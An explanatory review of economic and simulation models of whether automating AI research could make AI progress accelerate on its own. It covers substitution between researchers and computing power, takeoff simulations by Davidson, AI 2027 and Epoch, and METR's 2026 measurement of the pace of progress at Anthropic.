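AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) describes how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure it by how far the mix of inputs shifts when relative prices change. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages raises computing per researcher by 2%. If σ is 0.5, the same fall raises it by only 0.5%, because each researcher can make little use of extra chips.

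When σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, research effort F is

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

where K is the computing power for experiments. If K stays at 1, then F is 1 when L is 1 and can never exceed 2, because the term 0.5/K does not shrink. The table compares this case with easier substitution.

| Research labour, with computing power fixed at 1 | F at σ = 0.5 | F at σ = 1 | F at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
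| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

When σ = 0.5, even unlimited researchers would only double research output. If λ is 0.6, that doubling speeds up progress by 52%. The three columns differ little when labour doubles, so a laboratory would learn little about its eventual bottleneck from a small increase in staff.

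Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, with computing power fixed:

- If σ is above 1, growth runs to infinity when λ is greater than β, as it does without a bottleneck.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ is first multiplied by the weight of labour. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and equal weights, the growth exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.9.
- If σ is below 1, growth runs to infinity only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

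Even with σ below 1, growth may accelerate for a while. Suppose σ is 0.5, and research labour starts at a tenth of computing power in the units of the formula. A 1% rise in labour then raises research effort by about 0.9%, and with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 the growth exponent is about 1.15. The acceleration ends when the exponent drops below 1, which happens once labour exceeds half of computing power. By then efficiency has risen fivefold.

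### Opposite answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, which describes how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. They assumed that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips, so σ can be inferred from how the mix responds to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make computing power a weak bottleneck.

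Their other specification replaces computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as computing got cheaper. This specification gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

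The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic specifications depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If AI systems became much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, they could do more with the same chips, and even the pessimistic specification would leave room for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu assume no such improvement. They do note one sign against their optimistic specification. If it were right, the estimate should not have changed when they accounted for the size of the largest models.

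The data are too weak to settle the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs, which would make the ratio nine instead of a third. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would.

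Software progress may also depend on the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements to algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute is fixed at 10, capability cannot exceed 100, no matter how good the algorithms get. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If chips stopped improving, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale.

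### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but expects friction to offset much of the gain and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

His first source of friction is that AI is best at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test, while building a leading model means balancing many goals at once. He attributes over 90% of the difficulty of the later stages of training to the last one to three per cent of performance. He also doubts that laboratories can use huge numbers of AI agents well. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day, and similar agents tend to propose similar solutions. He adds that people will still decide who gets expensive computing power.

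In the model, agents that duplicate one another's work lower λ, growing complexity raises β, and scarce human judgement is a bottleneck with σ below 1. Lambert's argument about duplicated work is not enough by itself, because λ = 0.6 already includes a lot of duplication and can still give p = 1.2. His case is stronger if human judgement remains essential, but he supports that with experience rather than measurements. Anthropic's report that AI already does about a quarter of its AI research with only high-level supervision also suggests that the need for close direction is shrinking.

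### From the laboratory to the economy

Economists first studied these bottlenecks in models of the whole economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage of automation. In their model, production consists of many tasks that machines gradually take over. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hard to improve, even when machines do everything else very well. They also showed that growth can become explosive if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

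*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research as a network. In its technological loop, AI helps improve software and chips, and progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In its economic loop, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra income in more computing power and research. Growth becomes super-exponential, which the paper calls explosive, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

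In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the work for general readers, Davidson and colleagues report that the threshold is only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. A task in chip research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as a task in producing final goods, because chip research has had much milder diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

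These figures depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks that cap output. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but the six-year simulation leaves the bottlenecks out. Output could also take many decades to reach infinity if the threshold is passed by only a small margin.

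Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the bottlenecks at the centre. They call the slowest essential tasks "weak links". If AI made tasks that account for a share s of the economy infinitely productive, total output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When s and σ are both 0.5, the factor is 2, as in the research example. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5. Automating cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by 50% at the same σ, or by just under 20% at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer.

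They then simulated an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. When they based the simulation on American business since 1950, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 were 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. When they assumed that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income became infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people.

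Besides weak links, two of Jones and Tonetti's assumptions also contribute to the gap between six years and several decades. First, they use the economy-wide estimate of diminishing returns, with λ = 1 and β = 3, which is much steeper than the record of chip research suggests. Second, they assume that a single process automates goods and research together. Their model therefore cannot represent a laboratory that automates software research while people still run kindergartens and rewire houses, a scenario close to the one Davidson and colleagues simulate.

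The historical part of the work is also uncertain. It relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks industries had automated each year. Based on these estimates, machines in American business had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Halving the estimated rate of automation reduced this minimum to 0.1 points.

The weak-link argument is most convincing for national income, which depends on care workers and electricians as well as programmers. AI research may not have equally weak links, and the conflicting estimates from Whitfill and Wu do not settle the question. Slow income growth would also not necessarily mean that little had changed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links can delay the benefits of AI and still bring its dangers sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain.

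Some forecasters think the chip loops are more likely than the software loop to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of doing so by itself once AI does the research, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. These numbers are judgements. The chip loops would also take effect more slowly, because they depend on factories.

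### Multiplying along the loops and adding them up

Cunningham and colleagues offer a rule that covers most of these models. They draw an arrow from each input to whatever it affects and label it with an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. A forecaster multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds the results for all the loops. If the total is above 1, the model implies a self-sustaining acceleration.

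Jones's equation has one feedback loop, in which existing technology affects the search for more, with a strength of 1 − β. AI adds a second loop, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose that making algorithms 1% more efficient provides 1% more research labour, and that each 1% of extra labour produces 0.6% more progress. The second loop's strength is then 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 when β = 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 when β = 0.8, the same two growth exponents as before.

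Researchers can apply the rule by measuring the elasticities, without agreeing on the exact formula by which people, machines and chips produce research. But the elasticities can change, so a total above 1 today may not stay above 1 next year. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, and so to cause growth spurts of this kind.

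Even with a total above 1, the acceleration may also be narrow. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without getting equally good at the broader work the economy depends on. The research loop would then sustain itself, but economic output might hardly speed up.

Adding economic loops makes the arithmetic harder because software and computing power now build up together. The general test, from Davidson and colleagues, is whether the largest eigenvalue of a table of all the elasticities is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole system amplifies itself. In a simple case, the contributions of the software and economic loops can be added. With β = 0.8, dividing the AI loop by one minus the other software loop gives 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75, which is the returns ratio. If AI that is 1% more capable earns a company 0.3% more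 to invest in training compute, and 1% more training compute makes AI 1% more capable, the economic loop adds 0.3. The total is 1.05, so the two loops together sustain an acceleration, though neither could alone. The extra chips still take time to build, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar test, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. It finds that improvements shared between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. Suppose two equal laboratories each have an internal loop of 0.7, and each speeds up the other with a strength of 0.4. The total is 1.1, but a laboratory that measured only its own loop would conclude that research was not accelerating.

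## Simulating how fast automated AI research would go

The equations in the previous section can show whether AI research would sustain its own acceleration. A takeoff simulation runs them forward from an assumed starting point, often the day AI can do all the work of AI research, to estimate how many months the acceleration would take and how far it would go. The people who build the best-known simulations draw on one another's estimates, so agreement between their models is weaker evidence than it seems.

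### What happens in each time step

A simple simulation tracks the efficiency of AI software, the available computing power, the amount of research labour and the share of research tasks that AI can do. In each time step, perhaps a month long, the program does the following:

1. It adds up the research labour from human staff and from the AI copies that the chips can run.
2. It combines that labour with the computing power available for experiments to get the month's research effort.
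3. It adds the effort to the running total and works out how much software efficiency has risen.
4. It updates the computing power and the share of tasks that AI can do.

The next month starts with better software, and so with more research labour.

Nobody knows the right values for several of the inputs, such as the returns ratio r. The modeller therefore chooses a range for each one and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the model thousands of times with new values drawn at random from those ranges. The result might be the share of runs in which efficiency rises a thousandfold within a year. That share is only as reliable as the ranges, which are often the modeller's own judgement.

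### Four doublings by hand

Software efficiency has recently doubled roughly every nine months. Suppose full automation makes research three times faster, so the first doubling takes three months, and computing power then stays fixed. Suppose also that no research effort is duplicated (λ = 1).

The returns ratio, r, is the number of doublings of efficiency gained for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. At r = 1.2, the work grows 1.78-fold and each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, while at r = 0.7 the work grows 2.69-fold and each doubling takes 35% longer.

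| Doubling | Length at r = 1.2 (months) | Total so far | Length at r = 0.7 (months) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 2.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Third | 2.4 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 19.8 |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to 27.5 months, at which point the equation reaches infinity. In practice, growth would first reach a ceiling or be limited by the shortest possible loop. At r = 0.7, the fifth doubling takes almost ten months, slightly longer than doublings took before automation. The first four still take only 20 months in total, instead of 36 at the pre-automation pace.

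Duplicated effort brings the two cases closer together. With λ = 0.6, four doublings take about 11 months at r = 1.2 and 16 months at r = 0.7. The first case still speeds up and the second still slows down, because λ affects the pace at a given r but not the threshold r must exceed for progress to accelerate.

### A large speed-up without runaway growth

The slowdown at r = 0.7 happens because the example allows no new chips. As in the previous section, steady growth in computing power would prevent this slowdown. With chips doubling once a year, software would double about every five months. That growth would be much faster than today's, though it would not accelerate by itself.

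The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that fully automating AI research would probably speed it up greatly. One reason is the sudden increase in research labour. He thinks extra staff have contributed little to recent progress, because good recruits are scarce, newcomers need training, and large teams divide work badly. By his estimate, tripling a company's workforce in a year helps about as much as making its existing employees 1.3 times faster. Automated researchers that think faster would avoid some of these problems. The other reason is that new chips become more valuable after automation, because they can run automated researchers as well as experiments.

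Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* turns this argument into a formula. It defines r_cog as the returns ratio for research labour with computing power held fixed. When r_cog is below 1, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further r_cog per cent, then r_cog² per cent, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − r_cog) per cent, which is 2% at r_cog = 0.5, about 3.3% at 0.7 and 10% at 0.9. The calculator also allows for a research workforce that grows faster after automation, because more computing power can run more AI researchers and train better ones.

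Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to software progress and have been growing at the same rate. If automation doubles the growth rate of the workforce, the two inputs together grow 1.5 times as fast. With r_cog at two thirds, feedback triples that figure, so software progress becomes 4.5 times as fast. With r_cog at one half, it becomes three times as fast. Davidson's quick guesses for all the values gave 3.3. With the 3.3 figure, if software accounts for half of AI progress and chips for the other half, overall AI progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

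The calculator assumes that computing power keeps growing at today's rate. If investment in chips has slowed by the time AI automates research, the speed-up will apply to a slower starting pace. The formula is also very sensitive to r_cog near the threshold. Raising r_cog from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the feedback factor, and measurements of AI research are far too imprecise to distinguish those values.

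Automation might also speed up research less than the calculator suggests if AI systems learn slowly. Current language models acquire most of their deeper skills in training, so mastering a new field may have to wait until the next model is trained, even if the current one reasons 200 times faster than a person. AI could then do all the research without doing it much faster. Greenblatt responds that AI able to automate everything within the current approach would probably also be good enough to find a better one. This is plausible, but it assumes that "full automation" already includes the ability to make major discoveries.

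A related doubt is whether AI researchers could quickly improve their *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If researchers acquire taste mainly by seeing the results of experiments, AI researchers that have just reached the human level have no obvious source of better taste, and scarce computing power limits how fast they can acquire it. On the other hand, they could learn from the records of every experiment in the laboratory, while people have to pass such knowledge on to one another. They could also write more efficient code to run more experiments on the same chips.

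### How far the chips would hold research back

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with far fewer researchers and much less working time than today's laboratories, but the same total computing power. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a laboratory with a huge number of fast AI researchers to make much more.

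The comparison is a useful check on the view that only chips matter, but someone could accept that having much less labour would slow research greatly and still reject the claim that having much more would speed it up greatly. In the previous section's formula with σ = 0.5, cutting research labour to a fiftieth reduces research effort to about 4% of its old level, while multiplying labour by fifty less than doubles research effort.

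The asymmetry is milder when labour and computing power can replace each other more easily. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a substitution parameter, ρ, of −0.2, which corresponds to σ of about 0.83. Fifty times as much labour then makes research about five times as fast, and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make it only about 30 times as fast. Epoch's researchers, whom Forethought quotes, object that any acceleration driven by software would last only until it reached such a limit.

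If a thirtyfold speed-up started immediately, software that used to double every nine months would at first double in nine days. But effort could not increase any further, and at r = 1.2 and λ = 1 each doubling would need 1.78 times as much work as the last. The first four doublings would take about three and a half months in total, and the first ten would take about ten years.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

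Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) simulated an earlier period, from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. It measured AI capability by training compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In each time step, companies invest more, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Larger training runs then produce AI that can do more tasks, including some in chip and software research, which speeds up progress in the next step.

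The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson estimated about a 65% chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration. He expected such an acceleration to multiply efficiency by 100 to 1,000 before it ended.

The result depended heavily on how much more training compute the last tasks required than the first 20%. His central guess was about 10,000 times as much. If adjusted training compute had kept growing tenfold a year, that increase would have taken four years. Automation along the way shortened the time, but a millionfold gap would have lengthened it regardless of how automation affected research.

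Runs with an early arrival also tended to have a fast takeoff. When full automation required relatively little computing power, AI reached it soon and crossed the remaining gap quickly. It would therefore be a mistake to combine an early arrival date with the median takeoff across all runs.

Critics pointed out that the model left out several sources of delay. It assumed that people moved to new work immediately when AI took over their old tasks, although the remaining tasks might need rare senior researchers. It did not include shortages of training data, and it assumed that companies never paused for safety or regulation. Other critics thought the model underestimated the speed of progress once AI had automated everything, because it might have treated better AI as more workers of the same quality.

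### How large an explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, started where the 2023 model ended, with AI that had fully automated AI research. They held computing power fixed and drew three inputs at random:

- Automation initially made software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast.
- The returns ratio started between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of about 1.2, and fell as software approached its limit.
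- Efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching that limit.

They counted a tenfold gain in efficiency as one year of AI progress at the recent pace, which includes the contribution of new chips. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one.

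The limit has little effect on the first figure, because even its lowest value leaves room for six years of progress. It has a large effect on the second, because in roughly half the draws efficiency cannot rise by ten orders of magnitude, which rules out ten years of progress whatever the returns ratio.

Davidson based the range for the limit on interviews about how far AI could surpass the human brain's efficiency, which reviewers then checked. He accepted in the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that the true uncertainty was far wider than the simulation's range. He also accepted that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely, so the 20% is a weaker estimate than the 60%.

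The simulation also went directly from no automation to full automation. Real laboratories will partly automate their research first, and will find many of the easier improvements that way before full automation. Greenblatt roughly corrected for this by comparing full automation with the AI of eight months earlier. With his guesses for the inputs and no runaway growth, the model still gave about 2.5 years of progress in the first year.

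### From milestones to equations

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, sets out four milestones for the automation of AI research. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the programming work of a leading AI company better and faster than its staff. The next three are a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and a general superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to cross it without AI help, then divided that time by the speed-up that AI would provide.

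Their central estimates were four years of human work for the first gap, 19 for the second and 95 for the third, but they gave a 15% chance that the first gap would not exist. AI would make research 5 times as fast at the first milestone, then 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast at the next three. If the speed-up rises smoothly between milestones, this century-plus of human work would take less than a year: four or five months for the first gap, two to four for the second and less than two for the third.

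The early speed-ups matter most. The second gap needs almost five times as much human work as the first, yet it takes less time. If the superhuman coder made research only twice as fast instead of five times, the first gap could easily double in length, while a similar error near superintelligence would add only weeks. The method depends on judging both the size of each gap and the speed at each milestone, and the estimates of human time are hard to check because they concern research that nobody has done.

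The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which calculates the speed-ups from equations. In the model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then keeps improving beyond the best human researchers. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. An acceleration can sustain itself if better taste leads to still better taste faster than new ideas get harder to find.

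In one run that narrowly misses such an acceleration, AI still makes a little over two years of progress in the year after full automation. AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top human experts at nearly all cognitive work in slightly less than a year. Over the same year, the speed-up in software research rises from 24-fold to 270-fold.

The 24-fold speed-up and the "two years of progress" use different baselines. The speed-up compares AI researchers with what people could achieve alone at the same point, when many easy improvements have already been made. The two years are measured at the recent pace of progress. Reading the speed-up as 24 years of progress in one year could therefore overstate the result more than tenfold.

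Greenblatt thinks the model somewhat underestimates the speed of takeoff, because in it the speed and number of AI researchers matter only for coding. Laboratories in the model also cannot switch to research that needs fewer chips when labour becomes plentiful. But the model represents the trade-off between labour and experiments in more detail than Davidson and Houlden do, so it is better suited to studying that bottleneck.

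### Adding investment across the economy

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates the whole economy. In each period, people divide output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software. Larger training runs allow AI to automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The main inputs are how much computing power is needed to automate all tasks, how easily tasks can replace one another, and how quickly investment can grow without becoming wasteful.

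With the standard settings, economic growth rises far above its historical rate before AI automates every task. The optimal investment in AI under the model is also much higher than what companies invest. Companies may be missing an opportunity, or the model may omit risks they are right to worry about. The basic version also assumes that investors know in advance how much computing power automation will need, which neither real investors nor the people setting the parameter know.

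GATE is a poor check on Davidson and Houlden's estimate for the first year after automation, because they hold chips fixed and estimate the effect of software improvements alone, while GATE mainly models the slower feedback loop through investment.

### Which input moves the answer

The hand-worked model gives a rough test of the inputs Davidson and Houlden used. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes with fixed chips, λ = 1 and no limit on software. Each row changes either the initial speed-up or r and keeps the other at its middle value, which is 8 for the speed-up and 1.2 for r.

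| Input | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up: 2, 8 or 32 | 28 months | 7 months | 1.8 months |
| Returns ratio: 0.4, 1.2 or 3.6 | about 1,700 years | 7 months | 2.8 months |

When the returns ratio, r, is below 1, it matters more than anything else. At r = 0.7, the gain takes about five years, and at 0.4 it effectively never happens. When r is above 1, the initial speed-up becomes more important. Tripling r from 1.2 to 3.6 shortens the time to the gain by 60%, while quadrupling the initial speed-up shortens it by 75%. A forecaster who already believes that growth will sustain itself should therefore spend less time refining r and more time estimating the initial speed-up.

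The 1,700-year figure assumes that the world makes no new chips in all that time, so it should not be read as a forecast. Paradigm, an investment firm, warns against treating its *RSI Simulator* as a realistic forecast either. The player of this game runs an AI laboratory, and Paradigm chose the parameters for teaching.

The 60% from Davidson and Houlden is also conditional on AI having already automated AI research. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that happening by a certain date would put the chance that it happens by then and that three years of progress are compressed afterwards at 30%. The estimate also assumes that companies use the automated researchers at full speed, so a pause for safety would change the outcome even if every technical input were right.

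Averages can mislead when the range for r includes 1. If a forecaster gives equal weight to r = 1.2 and r = 0.7, and the first doubling takes three months, a thousandfold gain takes 19 months at 1.2 and more than 13 years at 0.7. The average is about seven and a half years, which is far from both. Reporting the two cases separately, with the probability of each, is more informative.

### How well anyone knows r

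Daniel Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) supplied much of the argument for values of r above 1. They compared past improvements in algorithms with the growth of research effort and concluded that the gains from AI improving AI could more than offset diminishing returns. Epoch's earlier estimates of r included about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

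Eth and Davidson also thought researchers could work around the months needed to train each new model and the cost of experiments, for example by improving existing models instead of starting again and by running smaller experiments. These workarounds suggest that an acceleration is possible, but they do not establish how much speed would remain after using them.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the estimates of r rest on weak data and badly specified models. The estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give substantial probability to values above 1, but their uncertainty extends well below 1. Counts of research papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and counts of a laboratory's own staff and chips miss the academic research it uses. Measures of progress often rely on long-run averages, which can hide a recent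 acceleration.

Such errors can easily put r on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose efficiency doubled ten times while measured research effort doubled eight times, giving r = 1.25. If outside research meant the true effort had doubled twelve times, r would be 0.83. More simulation runs could not correct the mistake, because every run would use the same faulty data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore recommends targeted experiments on AI research itself.

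## Measuring whether AI progress already sustains itself

The clearest test would be to freeze a laboratory's staff, chips and budget for a year and see whether its percentage rate of progress kept rising. Leading laboratories have no reason to try this. Their staff and computing power have been growing roughly threefold a year, which would drive progress even if AI did none of the research. Researchers therefore have to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from its parts.

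Cunningham and colleagues, whose rule for adding up feedback loops appeared earlier, made a rough attempt in September 2026. They multiplied three numbers:

- the returns ratio, r
- the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the points the index gains when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient, which is one unit on a natural-logarithm scale.

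AI progress sustains itself if the product is above 1.

### The 15% threshold

The economists set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seemed to be growing about threefold a year. They took the efficiency figure from a 2024 estimate for language models and the effort figure from the growth of laboratory headcounts and of the world's stock of AI chips. For the index they used 6.5 points, the slope of a line through Epoch's scores plotted against the models' training compute. Using this slope treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable.

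With these values, a threefold gain in efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. Since r is 1, repeating that gain the next year takes three times as much research effort. AI can supply the whole increase only if 7 extra points of capability triple research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

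The threshold moves a long way when the growth rates change.

| Efficiency growth in a year | Research effort growth in a year | Returns ratio, r | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.48 | 32% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold efficiency growth, which covers every stage of building a model. However, at 6.5 points per unit, a tenfold gain should raise the index by 15 points a year without any extra chips. The leading score has been rising by only about 14 points a year, even with ever larger training runs, so the tenfold estimate does not fit well with the rest of the calculation. The threshold may also be higher, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding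 agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### The 9% estimate

The economists estimated how much each point speeds up researchers by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model had not made researchers faster, since studies at the time found no clear benefit and one influential study found that AI slowed programmers down. For the end of the period, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point.

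Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%. They also point out that making people faster at their tasks raises research effort by less than the speedup, because experiments need chips as well as people.

But 9% is an average over a period when the gains were probably growing. Suppose AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points, the boost Anthropic staff reported in an earlier survey, and four times as productive after sixteen. Each of the last six points would then have raised productivity by about 18%, which is above the threshold.

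Their paper can also be used to make a different estimate, which is less favourable to acceleration. The value of a point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 15% a point, and no laboratory publishes what share it spends this way.

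Different methods can therefore place the loop above or below the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Capability trends

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the METR time horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic illustrates this with three of its own models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours.

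Taken alone, those three examples show growth slowing rather than accelerating. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so its doubling time lengthened from under three months to four months. Three models are too few to overturn a trend based on many, but they show how easily the choice of models can change the conclusion.

METR's time horizon can no longer show whether AI progress already sustains itself. Claude Mythos Preview has reached 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements, and METR placed it "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from the spring of 2026, it would be about 64 hours by the end of the year, far outside the range of the current tasks.

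The Epoch index still has room to rise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest possible sign of acceleration, and reports Epoch's view that a faster trend began in early 2024. Epoch estimates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is a steady pace. A bend in early 2024 came about a year before coding agents were widely used, so AI systems doing research are unlikely to have caused it.

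### A year of fourteen points

If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a year's gain of 14 points multiplies productivity by about 3.3. At the 15% threshold, the same gain multiplies it by about 7.

Anthropic's staff polls allow a crude comparison. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In October, staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times in informal polls on the company's messaging system. The index would normally gain about eight points in those seven months. If each point raised the multiple by 9%, it would grow from four to about 8. If each point raised it by 15%, it would reach between 12 and 13.

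The polls are poor evidence that Anthropic has reached the threshold, although their figures seem to put it there. The March figure is a median, while the October figure is the top of a range. METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a company does not speed up as much as its employees do. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

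METR also measured progress at Anthropic more directly, working with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to training data, computing data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

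METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the 90% speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, which means AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's own finding in September that AI had not brought a sustained twofold acceleration.

A near doubling does not require a self-sustaining loop. At 9% per point, the three numbers in the calibration multiply to a little under 0.6. By the same series as in Davidson's speed-up calculator, capability would eventually grow a little over twice as fast as without AI's help, and would keep that pace as long as staff and chips kept growing as before.

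If the speed-up has already settled, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a loop strength between about 0.2 and 0.7, well below 1. But a loop stronger than 1 would also produce a speed-up of 1.9 at some point as the speed-up rose. Checking whether the pace keeps rising while staff and chips grow no faster than before would distinguish the two cases. Even a clear answer would hold only for the present range of capability, for the reasons given in the discussion of growth equations.

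METR's figure has other weaknesses. Anthropic's index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and had no confidence in the conclusion.

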